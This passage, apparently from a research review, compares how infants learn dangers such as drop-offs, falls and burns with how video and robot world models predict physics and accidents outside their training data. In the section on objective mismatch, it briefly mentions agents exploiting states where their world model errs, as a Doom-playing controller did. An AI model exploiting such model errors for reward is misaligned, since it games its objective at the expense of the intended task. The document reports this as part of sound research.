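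The results for play itself are less clear. In the first study, 49% of the children chose the third machine to keep for work, but the children split about evenly among all three when choosing one to keep for play. Yiu and colleagues say that the children's greater liking for the random machine could be noise or a real interest in new information. The experiments also didn't compare children who acted with children who only watched, so they are better evidence that children care about control than of how much control teaches them.

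Empowerment doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad. A toddler who discovers that pulling his sister's hair always makes her shriek has found a very controllable outcome, even though it hurts her.

### Learning about drop-offs

Researchers have studied drop-offs in more detail than any other danger in the home. They began with the visual cliff, a platform beside an apparent sheer drop covered with safety glass. In one study of infants aged 7.5 to 8.5 months, 35% of those with 11 days of crawling experience avoided the drop, compared with 65% of those with 41 days. This difference could mean that crawling teaches babies to fear heights, or that it teaches them that bodies fall when nothing is underneath.

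In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) tested this by removing the glass. She put 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a real gap, 76 centimetres deep and adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres across, with a toy on the far side and an experimenter ready to catch them. Each baby faced the gap both while sitting, when they could lean out for the toy, and while crawling. Adolph first measured the widest gap each baby could manage in each posture, and judged how risky a gap was against that limit.

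| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience in the posture | 104 days | 45 days |
| Average widest gap managed | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Fell, as a share of trials with risky gaps | 19% | 61% |

The same babies judged the gap well while sitting but went straight into it while crawling. Six of them attempted every gap while crawling, including the 90-centimetre one. A general fear of heights can't explain the difference, since it would have held the babies back in both postures.

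Falling during the session didn't help babies avoid the gap either. When the researchers presented the same gap again after a fall, the baby tried to cross it on 88% of trials. Most babies fussed a little when they fell, so they apparently didn't enjoy it.

Adolph concludes that babies learn how far they can lean or reach in a particular posture before they lose their balance. Each posture involves different muscles, a different pivot and a different view of the ground, so a baby has to learn the limits again for each one. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) describes similar cases. New walkers refused to go down a 36-degree slope on hands and knees, then tried to walk down it moments later. Babies who could move sideways while holding a handrail judged a gap in the rail precisely, but stepped into a 90-centimetre gap in the floor.

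Within a familiar posture, though, babies apply what they have learned flexibly. Experienced babies judged slopes, gaps and bridges well the first time they met them. Experienced walkers also adjusted when researchers made balancing harder with lead-weighted shoulder packs. A baby who would walk down a 20-degree slope with a light pack might attempt only 16 degrees with a heavy one. A rule such as "slopes are dangerous" would not help them adjust, because whether a slope is dangerous depends on the baby.

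If robots learn in a similar way, a model that accurately predicts which pushes are safe with one gripper may have to learn this again from scratch with another. The infant results only suggest this, because a baby learning to walk also has new muscles to control and a new view of the floor. But they do show that a learner can foresee a danger well in one situation and still go over the edge in another, even with the same hazard in plain sight.

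### Why falling is cheap

Babies get a lot of practice at falling. According to *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, infants between 12 and 19 months old average 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that new walkers fall 32 times an hour and experienced crawlers 17 times. But the walkers also travel about three times as far, and the difference in falls disappears once the researchers adjust for how much and how far the babies move.

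Hardly any of these falls do harm. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a "pyramid of pain". Its base is the more than 90% of falls that are unremarkable, after which babies are usually playing again within two seconds. About 30% of infants have had a fall that their caregivers still remember months later, 3% have had one that needed medical attention, and 0.0003% die from a fall. Babies are rarely hurt mainly because they are small. A baby's fall involves about one-eighteenth of the energy it would if the baby were as big and fast as an adult.

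Ossmy and colleagues wanted to know whether such mild consequences help babies learn to walk. They couldn't observe the same baby growing up with different consequences for falling, so they used simulated two-legged robots. The robots practised on paths that 75 infants had taken around a playroom, and the penalty for falling ranged from zero to 100 times the usual value. Across 12,500 simulations, the robots that trained with no penalty walked furthest and best, even though the final score for walking quality included the usual penalty for falls. Their advantage was larger on paths they hadn't practised.

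Even with "no penalty", falling reduced the robot's reward because it interrupted the walk and the robot covered less ground. The result is therefore about whether extra punishment helps in learning to walk, where failures are frequent and mild. Babies can learn to avoid a particular place if falls there are repeated and predictable. Ossmy and colleagues mention infants who fell repeatedly into a visibly marked foam pit and became warier of it.

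A robot learning to handle a mug should practise where possible in ways that make failure do little harm, for instance with cold water in plastic cups. It would then have thousands of spills to learn from, but no scalds. Similarly, a toddler who has been falling over for a year has a huge number of examples of losing balance and perhaps one or two of serious pain.

### A parent's face

Caregivers can warn a child about a danger before the child has any experience of it. The best-known demonstration is a 1985 study by James Sorce and colleagues, described in *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016). One-year-olds came to the edge of a visual cliff with an apparent drop of 30 centimetres, while their mothers stood at the far side with either a happy or a fearful expression. When the mother looked happy, 74% of the babies crossed, but none crossed when she looked fearful.

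In a control version, the cliff was only a few centimetres deep. According to I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, nearly three-quarters of the babies didn't even look to their caregiver, and the rest crossed despite the caregiver's fearful expression. So the caregiver's expression seemed to matter only when the babies were unsure.

Karasik and colleagues have several objections. The deep cliff may not have been ambiguous, since most crawlers of that age avoid a real 30-centimetre drop, which they can't manage. The mothers had to hold a fixed expression in silence, and 40% of the babies dropped out of the study. In the fearful condition, 11 of the 17 babies went over the edge onto the safety glass before turning back, so they would have fallen at a real drop.

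Their own study therefore used a real drop-off with an adjustable height and an experimenter to catch the babies. Mothers could use words, gestures and expressions to encourage or discourage their babies. Experienced walkers, aged 18 months, followed their mother's advice only at the limit of their ability. They walked down tiny steps whatever she said, and refused to walk over dangerous ones even when she called them. The 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk behaved very differently:

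| Drop-off | Walked over when mother encouraged | Walked over when mother discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm beyond the baby's limit | 55% | 64% |
| 90 cm | 45% | 30% |

These percentages come from only ten babies, so the increase from 55% to 64% is probably due to chance. But the new walkers did notice the warnings, because they hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, as the other groups did. They then quite often went over anyway. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers don't realise that they can't judge the drop. A warning helps most when the learner has some idea of where its own predictions are unreliable. Experienced walkers in slippery Teflon-soled shoes apparently had some idea of this, because they started taking their mothers' advice on slopes they would normally have walked down without hesitation.

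### Hurting other people

One-year-olds can take some account of danger to somebody else. *Dangerous Ground* reports an experiment in which 32 thirteen-month-olds watched an agent risk a fall to reach its goals. The agent moved the same way each time, and only the depth of the possible fall changed. The infants were sensitive to this depth when they worked out how much the agent valued each goal. This comes close to foreseeing harm, since they had to consider a fall that the agent was trying to avoid. Yet many babies of about this age will step off a 90-centimetre drop themselves, so the knowledge that helps them interpret another's actions evidently doesn't always guide their own.

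It is less clear whether babies think it is bad for one character to treat another badly. A 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to show that they do. Babies watched a character try to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up, and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Other laboratories have struggled to repeat such results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to replicate a related puppet experiment, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, and failed both times. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the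 helper.

The largest test is ManyBabies 4, which Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2025. Thirty-seven laboratories ran the hill experiment the same way, and the analysis included 567 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old. In the main condition, 49.3% of babies chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the shapes pushed an object with no face or goal, 55.9% chose the shape that pushed it up. Both results were consistent with chance.

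This is strong evidence against a preference in the hill experiment at that age, but it doesn't rule one out in older babies or with other measures. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found one using a scene with a ball and measuring where babies looked instead of what they reached for. Still, the hill result can no longer support the idea that babies are born with a dislike of those who harm others, and pushing someone down a hill in a cartoon was already different from burning them.

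Babies' own behaviour doesn't suggest such a dislike either. The psychologist Audun Dahl studied infants' use of force in the second year of life, using mothers' reports and observation. In a 2016 paper, he reported that most of the infants had hit, bitten or kicked someone without provocation. The infants were seldom upset at the time and sometimes seemed to enjoy it. Such acts became less common towards the second birthday. Much of this looks like exploration, and empowerment would predict it, because people respond to being hit or bitten more promptly than most things in a house respond to anything a baby does.

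Judith Smetana's work suggests how children come to see hitting as wrong. In interviews she published in 1981, children between about two and a half and five said that hitting would be wrong even at a nursery with no rule against it. They were more likely to say that breaking a convention, such as where to put toys away, would be all right without a rule. Smetana also observed that when one toddler hit another or took a toy, the victim cried or protested, and adults often drew attention to the hurt. When a toddler broke a convention, mostly adults responded, with commands or reminders of the rule. Children therefore get different evidence about the two kinds of misbehaviour, and the evidence about hitting comes partly from the person they hit.

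These observations don't prove that the responses cause the judgements, because children are also developing in other ways at that age. But the order of events fits that explanation, since toddlers use force freely, see what it does to people, hear adults explain it, and later call it wrong. They get the experience by acting on people, but they learn whether what they did was good or bad mostly from the victims and the adults.

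### Harms that most children never experience

Most children learn to be careful with kettles and stoves without being badly burned. *Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children* describes an Italian birth cohort in which the parents of 2,751 children reported 81 burns and scalds in the second year of life, or about three for every hundred children. Falls from raised surfaces were seven times as common.

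Mild pain is part of the explanation. A child who touches a cup that is slightly too hot feels both the heat and a signal that it is bad, so nobody has to label the example. Children with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, lack this signal, and they often burn themselves, break bones and bite their tongues despite their parents' warnings. A robot with a temperature sensor is more like these children than like others, because it would record the difference between 20 and 70 degrees but feel no pain at the higher temperature.

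Parents keep hot drinks out of reach and put gates on stairs, which leaves gaps in a toddler's experience much like those that force limits and soft toys leave in a robot's. But a parent who moves a hot mug usually reacts as well. If the parent gasps when the child reaches for it, the child can learn something about scalds without being scalded.

Children can learn far more of this from language. Lange and Kording point out that people learn causes from explanations as well as from their own interventions, and that they turn to mental simulation when intervening would be difficult or harmful. Blame helps too, because it makes people consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A child told "If you'd pulled that cloth, the tea would have landed on you" can learn what the action would have caused and whom it would have hurt, without anyone getting hurt. Lange and Kording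 also note that people readily extend causal knowledge from one kind of object to another, such as from cups to bowls, so a warning about tea can help a child avoid spilling soup.

This doesn't prove that a machine needs a parent or a body that feels pain. Engineers can add sensors and accident footage, or train a model on text that describes accidents, and a machine might learn from these in ways a child couldn't. But the studies of children give little reason to expect that more object play would teach a machine what people care about. Toddlers act on the world all day, with better hands than most robots and with people around them who cry, gasp and explain, yet they still take years to learn which outcomes matter to others.

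## Does learned physics hold outside the situations it was trained on?

The babies in Adolph's studies judged unfamiliar slopes and gaps well in a posture they had practised, but not in a new one. World models can also be given situations missing from their training data, and their predictions remain much more accurate under some kinds of change than others.

### A faster ball

Suppose a model learns from clips of balls rolling across a floor at 1 to 4 metres per second. It then gets the first few frames of a new clip and has to predict how far the ball will roll in the next second. If the new ball rolls at 2.5 metres per second, and the training clips include 2.4 and 2.6 but not 2.5, the model has to interpolate, or fill in between known values. If the training clips show red balls at every speed but blue balls only at low speeds, a fast blue ball requires recombination, because the clips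 include that colour and that speed but never together. A ball at 6 metres per second requires extrapolation, because its speed is outside the training range.

Very different models can pass a test of interpolation. One might copy the most similar training clip, while another might measure how far the ball moved between the last two frames and keep adding that distance. If the training speeds are a hundredth of a metre per second apart, the copying model is always within half a centimetre of the right answer inside the training range, so an ordinary test would barely distinguish the two. For the ball at 6 metres per second, which is outside that range, the copying model predicts 4 metres and is 2 metres short, while the other model is still right.

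Recombination matters most for planning. In the earlier example, the operator always pulls the mug back from the edge, so the recordings may include outward pushes and mugs near the edge, but never both together. A planner has to compare such combinations. *AnyGoal* therefore treats recombination as an essential test of an action-conditioned model, and a model that ignores its action input can't pass it.

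### Copying the nearest case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran all of these tests on video generators, which received video but no actions. Their simple simulator shows coloured balls that roll at a constant speed, collide or fall. They trained models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips, gave each model the first three frames of a new clip, and measured the error in the speed of the balls it generated.

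For steady rolling, a large model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the 0.010 that comes from the measuring method itself. Outside the range, its error was 0.427. Training on more clips did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

Interpolation worked only when the gaps in the training data were small. When Kang and colleagues removed all speeds between 1.25 and 3.75, the model changed the speed of medium-fast balls to match the slow or fast ones it was trained on. With a narrower gap, it mostly got them right.

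The errors resembled those of a model that copies the closest training example. After training only on fast balls, a model made slow balls speed up. When the researchers added mirror images of the training clips, so that fast balls rolled both ways, a slow ball sometimes turned round and rolled backwards, apparently because a mirrored clip was the closest match. Colour mattered most in determining which clip was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square straight after the opening frames, and this kind of change happened in all 1,400 test cases. In a kitchen, a model that matched cases in this way might predict that a white ceramic mug would behave like the white plastic cup it had played with.

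Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers made scenes from eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, using four kinds at a time, which gives 70 combinations. They held back ten of these for testing and asked people whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Wrong in familiar combinations | Wrong in new combinations |
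|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of clips rose tenfold along with the number of combinations, so the table doesn't show whether variety or quantity caused the improvement. But increasing quantity alone had done little for extrapolation, and Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to variety. That favours play, which can easily produce many combinations.

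The study is good evidence that a model can predict almost perfectly within its training range without having learned the rule behind the data. It is weaker evidence about what video models can learn in general, since the models it tested were trained only on flat shapes in one simulator.

### Cubes, rope, cloth and water

Adding actions does not solve the problem. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained action-conditioned video models on eight simulated tasks, one model per task, then tested them after changing something physical about each task. The models learned from recorded actions rather than choosing their own. Error in the table is the average squared difference from the true video, counted only where the picture moves and multiplied by 1,000.

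| Task | What was new in the test | Error on familiar cases | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Positions or number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Stack a cube | Direction of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Move a two-jointed arm | Goals in unvisited corners | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Push a cloth over a ball | Size and position of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
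| Push sand | Amount or layout of the sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Move a seven-jointed arm | Wider reach | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Push a rope | Longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some changes were larger than others and the amount of movement in the picture also affects the score. That may be why the cubes seem to get easier. Still, some small changes had large effects. The training ropes were 2 to 2.8 metres long, and a rope of 3.1 metres, about a tenth longer than the longest of them, raised the error fivefold.

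The water task is the closest to a kitchen accident. The model followed the movement of the pouring arm well, and its videos of unfamiliar amounts of water looked plausible. But sometimes it underestimated the amount, and part of the water disappeared. A robot that checked such a rollout for spills could miss one even if it had predicted its own movements correctly.

Larger models helped here, unlike in the 2024 results. Going from about 200 million to 800 million parameters cut the whole-picture error for the seven-jointed arm by 32% on new cases and 19% on familiar ones. For the cloth, the reductions were 16% and 7%. Even so, the largest model's error for the arm was nearly four times as high on new cases as on familiar ones. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models still rely heavily on appearance.

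### A lamp in an earthquake

The best evidence that a video model can learn a physical law, and not just copy training examples, comes from a study of hanging lamps. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators already trained on large, general video collections and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp swinging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Given the first frame and the ceiling's movement, each model had to generate the lamp's movement. The training objective included no physics terms.

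For small swings, a pendulum takes the same time whether it swings a little or a little more. For larger swings this stops being true, because gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly than a simple proportional rule would predict. If $T_0$ is the time for a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle in radians, then:

$$T(\theta_0) \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16}\right)$$

A lamp takes 7.1% longer to swing from 60 degrees than from 10 degrees. The training clips contained very little evidence of this. In two-second stretches of the clips, the nonlinear correction that accounts for the slowdown made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and most of that came from the 1% of stretches in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees. A model that ignored the correction would have scored almost as well in training. Yet five of the six models reproduced the slowdown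 when given two seconds of earlier motion.

When the researchers replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing whose timing did not depend on its size, the slowdown remained, only slightly weaker. This suggests the models weren't simply continuing the rhythm they had seen.

Several models also extrapolated. A lamp's effective length determines how fast it swings, and the training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. When tested on lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, three models, including Wan, the most accurate, made the shorter lamp swing faster than any training lamp and the longer one slower, every time. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away, so copying the nearest case can't explain the result.

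Wan's earlier training on a broad range of video probably explains part of the difference from the 2024 study. Li, Wang and colleagues trained two other models on the same lamps without that earlier training. On familiar kinds of case, these models had about half of Wan's error, but they extrapolated to new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. They were also smaller than Wan, so size may have contributed.

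Even models that had learned the law often failed when given only a single frame. Shown a lamp held at 60 degrees and about to drop, two models left it hanging in the air in every test. Only Wan reproduced the slowdown from a single frame, and only in three of four runs. The training lamps had always started at rest, so the models had no example of a lamp starting from such an angle. When given two seconds of earlier motion, one of the two models that had left the lamp frozen made it swing correctly. A model can therefore make a wrong prediction because it gets the current state wrong, even if it has learned how such states develop. A robot that turns round and captures only one frame of a tilting mug could make the same mistake.

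The models also had trouble with impacts. In a version of the test where a block rocks and hits the floor, the generated block lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost on impact. Neither more computation nor correcting the model's view of the earlier motion raised this to half. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that impacts are harder to learn because they are brief, whereas the slowdown affects every swing. V-JEPA also did poorly on collisions. This is a serious weakness for predicting harm, since a mug that falls for half a second may break in a few thousandths of a second.

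### Building the rule in

Another way to get extrapolation is to put part of the physics into the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, did this with a system called Latent Dynamics Reasoning. It describes each frame by the positions and spread of features in the image. From three frames, it calculates how fast these numbers are changing (their velocity $v$) and how fast the velocity is changing (their acceleration $a$). It then predicts each new state $s$ by adding them up:

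$$a_{t+1} = a_t + f_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_{t+1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + v_{t+1}$$

The network learns only $f_t$, a correction to the acceleration, while the additions that turn position, velocity and acceleration into the next position are fixed. If a ball is at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 metres in three frames, its velocity is 0.6 metres per frame and its acceleration is zero. As long as the learned correction stays near zero, the model predicts that the ball will be at about 1.8 metres in the next frame, even if its training data included no ball that fast.

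The tests match the example of the faster ball almost exactly. The researchers trained the system on simulated balls with speeds from 1 to 4, then tested it on speeds from 0.05 to 6 and on new sizes. One model learned five kinds of motion together. In a world 10 units across, its average position error rose from 0.050 within the training range to 0.068 outside it. The error of a video generator of the kind Kang and colleagues used rose from 0.086 to 0.592.

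| Average position error | Within the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rolling | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Falling under gravity | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| After a collision | 0.060 | 0.112 |

The error barely changes for steady rolling, which needs almost no learned correction. A collision changes the velocity abruptly, so most of the prediction has to come from the network, and the error nearly doubles. The gain comes largely from an assumption the designers chose because it suits moving objects. Li, Liu and colleagues say that the system may not handle changes in appearance, such as a colour that changes over time, so a hob that slowly starts to glow could be a problem. The system has only worked on simple simulated scenes.

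### When the usual outcome wins

Two mugs can look identical but slide or bounce differently. A robot could tell them apart by watching one move, if its model gave enough weight to what the robot saw. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does this in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, using simulated collisions between objects whose bounciness and relative mass weren't visible. They showed the model a short collision, then had it predict another that followed the same rule from a different start. The demonstrated rule was sometimes rare in the training data, where a common rule appeared up to 16 times as often.

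In the researchers' illustrated examples, an existing method called MaNGO predicted a path after the collision that matched the common rule more closely than the rule it had just been shown. Its average position error in the two-dimensional scenes was 0.18 metres, compared with 0.09 for the researchers' own method, RIFT. Two large video generators, which had no training on the task, had errors of 0.44 and 0.47. These averages show that the methods differ in accuracy, but the evidence for a bias towards common rules is weaker because it comes mainly from examples.

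RIFT makes the pull explicit and adjustable. It gives each candidate rule a cost $E$ for how badly it explains the demonstration, and chooses a rare rule over a common one only if:

$$E_{\text{common}} - E_{\text{rare}} > \tau \log\frac{n_{\text{common}}}{n_{\text{rare}}}$$

Here $n$ is how often each rule occurred in training, and $\tau$ sets how much this frequency counts. Suppose a robot has handled 16 plastic cups for every glass. With $\tau = 1$, glass must fit the demonstration better than plastic by about 2.8 units. If these units are natural logarithms of probability, what the robot saw must be more than 16 times as likely with glass as with plastic. With $\tau = 0$, any better fit is enough.

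Some preference for common outcomes is reasonable. After one blurry bounce, the object is more likely to be plastic than glass, and predicting plastic keeps the average error low. But mistaking glass for plastic is worse than the reverse. Ideally, the model would give accurate probabilities and the planner would weigh how bad each mistake would be, but a model that outputs a single future doesn't provide probabilities.

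*PhysiCalWorld* (2026) takes a similar approach with action-conditioned models, including DINO-WM and LeWM. It gives the model a short clip of interaction from which to infer the physics of its current surroundings, and its tests include physical parameters outside the training range.

Predictions that each look plausible may still be inconsistent with one another. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) points out that if a model predicts the results of different actions separately, each prediction may imply a different friction or mass for the same object. For example, a sliding mug stops after a distance $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its starting speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the model predicts that a push at 0.5 metres per second moves the mug 6 centimetres, and that a push twice as fast moves it 10. The first prediction implies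 a coefficient of about 0.2 and the second about 0.5. If the first is right, the faster push would move the mug 24 centimetres. With the table's edge 15 centimetres away, a planner using these predictions would consider both pushes safe, but the faster one would send the mug to the floor. *OneWorld* tries to prevent this by generating the futures jointly, with one shared estimate of the physics.

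### How small errors grow

A rollout can leave the training distribution even if it begins inside it, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Let $e_k$ be the error after $k$ steps and $\xi$ the new error that each step adds. The factor $J$ describes what the situation does to an error that is already there. Then:

$$e_{k+1} = J e_k + \xi, \qquad e_n = \xi\,\frac{J^n - 1}{J - 1}$$

When $J$ is exactly 1, the total is simply $n\xi$. If each step adds one millimetre, the error after 20 steps is:

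| Situation | $J$ | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A marble settling in a bowl | 0.8 | 5 mm |
| A mug sliding across a table | 1 | 20 mm |
| A tall glass starting to tip | 1.2 | 187 mm |

The values of $J$ are illustrative, but the pattern is general. In the bowl, the marble ends up at the bottom wherever the model first placed it, so early errors fade. Errors grow with a tipping glass, because a tiny difference in angle decides whether it falls or rocks back. Accidents often involve situations like the glass.

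The middle row assumes that every error points the same way. If the errors were independent and equally likely to point either way, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5 millimetres. In the lamp study, the errors did not cancel. Li, Wang and colleagues generated their clips in two-second pieces and found that the average error grew almost in proportion to the number of pieces, partly because each piece ran slightly late and nearly all of that delay carried over to the next. Starting each piece from the true recording instead of the model's own output removed 61 to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds, depending on the model.

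The formula also treats $\xi$ as constant, which is optimistic because later steps in a rollout may add larger errors than early ones. In training, these models always continued from a true recording, but in a rollout they continue from their own slightly wrong output, which is unlike anything they were trained on. A robot can limit the effect of these errors by observing the scene again after every action, or by checking its predictions against what its camera records, but neither helps much once the glass has tipped.

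### New materials, greater forces and people

The changes most likely to matter for harm are not the ones researchers have tested most. Xue and colleagues changed the size of a cloth and the amount of water, but did not replace the cloth with paper or the water with oil. Xiao and colleagues varied bounciness and mass, which are properties of materials, but their main tests used rules already seen in training, with different starting positions and speeds. Some studies test unseen objects, including work on PlayWorld, a world model trained on robot play, but a new object is often made of a familiar material.

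Researchers have studied greater force more, using faster balls, wider arm movements and larger swings. In each case the same smooth law applies outside the training range, so a model that has learned the law can extend it. Breakage is different because it has a threshold. Suppose a robot drops a mug from 5, 10 and 20 centimetres, and it survives each time. The recordings are consistent with both a mug that breaks at 25 centimetres and one that breaks at two metres. A model with the right law of motion can predict how fast the mug will hit the floor from a metre up, but not whether it will crack. Predicting that requires data from drops that broke similar mugs, or some other source of information.

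A different gripper or arm is also a new situation. *XEWorld* (2026) tests under controlled conditions whether action-conditioned models can predict the movements of robots they were not trained on.

*Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying human injury. It uses 1,487 real clips of accidents, mostly from a collection of people's mishaps, plus some cooking errors. The researchers marked the moment in each clip when the accident became unavoidable, such as when a running child begins to stumble, and had video generators continue from there. For some clips, people judged whether the generated video showed the same event as the real one. The researchers also tried adding a written warning to the prompt.

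| Video generator | Same event, no warning | Same event, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% | 62.2% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% | 19.4% |

When given no warning, the generators tended to show the person carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. This fits a bias towards common outcomes, since most people who run along a pavement stay on their feet. But the clips stop once the fall can no longer be avoided, so the fact that runners rarely fall doesn't justify the prediction.

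Wan-2.7's improvement shows that it can generate many of these accidents when a warning prompts it to, although the estimate is rough, with a margin of plus or minus about 16 percentage points. The warning also contained some of the forecast. A separate vision-language model wrote it after watching only the part of the clip before the accident, and described what was about to fail and what would probably follow. Because every clip ends in an accident, the test can't show how often the same warnings would produce false alarms in clips where nothing goes wrong.

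Peddi and colleagues did not supply any actions, so their results concern what happens to people in a video, not what a robot might do to them. The models of Xue and colleagues took actions as input, but there were no people in their scenes.

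## Why do accurate models miss failures, and does play data help?

A world model can have a low average error and still predict that a stumbling runner will stay upright. Training lowers the average error over all the recordings, but a robot about to push a mug needs a model that is right about a few particular outcomes. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and reported experiments in which better predictions of the next step did not always go with better control. To open a door, for example, a robot needs accurate predictions about the handle but may not need them for most of the room.

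Using the model to choose actions can make the mismatch worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, as the controller in the Doom game did. It may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey several families of remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

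### One accident in 10,000 clips

Suppose a video model learns from clips of a robot handling mugs, and its loss (the number that training reduces) is the average squared error over every pixel of every clip. In one clip in 10,000, a mug breaks, and the pieces cover 1% of the picture. The accident's share of the training pixels is:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

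If the errors on those pixels are of typical size, the accident contributes about a millionth of the loss. If they are 10 times the typical size, squaring makes them count 100 times as much, but the accident still contributes only about a hundredth of a percent. The model could probably lower its loss more by predicting the grain of the table slightly better.

This doesn't mean that models can't learn small effects. The accident is both small and rare, and the two properties affect training differently:

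| Share of training pixels affected | In every clip | In one clip in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole picture | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Covers 1% of the picture | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

An effect that covers 1% of every clip pushes the model in the same direction at every update. Once the model has learned the larger and easier parts, such effects make up a growing share of the remaining error. The video models trained on swinging lamps learned a correction for large swings that accounted for less than 1% of the motion, presumably because the same law governs every swing. A model has far fewer chances to learn from the broken mug. If each update uses 64 clips, a breakage appears in about one update in 156, and the updates in between may undo part of what the model learned from it.

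Rare effects and small effects also need different remedies. Adding breakages to the recordings makes them less rare. Breakages also cover only 1% of the picture, and giving more weight to the pixels around the mug makes them count for more, but neither remedy solves the other problem.

### Models that only have to be right about reward

Another remedy is to judge the model by how well it predicts reward rather than pixels, an idea Christopher Grimm and colleagues described in 2020 as value equivalence. A value-equivalent model can get the next state wrong as long as it correctly predicts how much reward will follow. MuZero is the best-known system of roughly this kind.

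Write $r$ for the true reward, $\hat{r}$ for the predicted one, and $v(s)$ for the total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $T$ gives the true probabilities of the next state and $F$ gives the model's, the model has to satisfy:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim F}[v(s')] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}[v(s')]$$

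The coffee robot earns a point per full mug, so it loses a point for a spill whether the coffee covers 1% of the picture or half of it. The size of the spill in the picture therefore no longer matters, but its rarity is still a problem, because one lost point in 10,000 clips hardly affects the average error.

The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward. If the reward only counts full mugs, a perfect value-equivalent model could treat coffee spilled on the floor and coffee spilled on a child's arm as the same state. Training a model to predict pixels would push it slightly towards telling them apart.

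A penalty in the reward changes this. If the penalty for a scald is 100 points and scalds happen in one clip in 10,000, a model that never predicts them has an average squared error of $100^2/10{,}000 = 1$, the same as if it were wrong by one point in every clip. But first somebody has to think of scalds, find examples and label them.

A model can also predict both pictures and outcomes. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict both what the camera would record and whether the robot had succeeded. The generated videos ended in the same outcome as the real recordings 92% and 90% of the time on two simulated tasks, and 90% of the time on a real robot. When the researchers removed the prediction of success, those figures fell to 68%, 70% and 80%. Training on outcomes can therefore improve the pictures too, at least for outcomes that somebody has labelled.

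### Hallucinated success

When a model predicts a good outcome for an action that fails, researchers call this hallucinated success, or optimism bias. Most robot recordings come from people demonstrating how to do a task properly. In these recordings, a gripper that closes near a cup nearly always lifts it, so a model can fit the data well by predicting a lift whenever the gripper gets close.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of video models for this error. It altered successful actions in ways that should make them fail, such as a weaker grip, an early release or a tilted wrist. The models received the original opening image with either the altered action or a description of that action in words. An automatic judge, which agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, then checked whether the generated video showed the failure. The scores ranged from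 12.8% to 87.2%.

The results for DreamDojo, a robot world model, show what happens after extra training on successful demonstrations:

| Model | Normal task completed | Failure shown when the action should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before | 14% | 48.7% |
| Smaller model, after | 92% | 23.1% |
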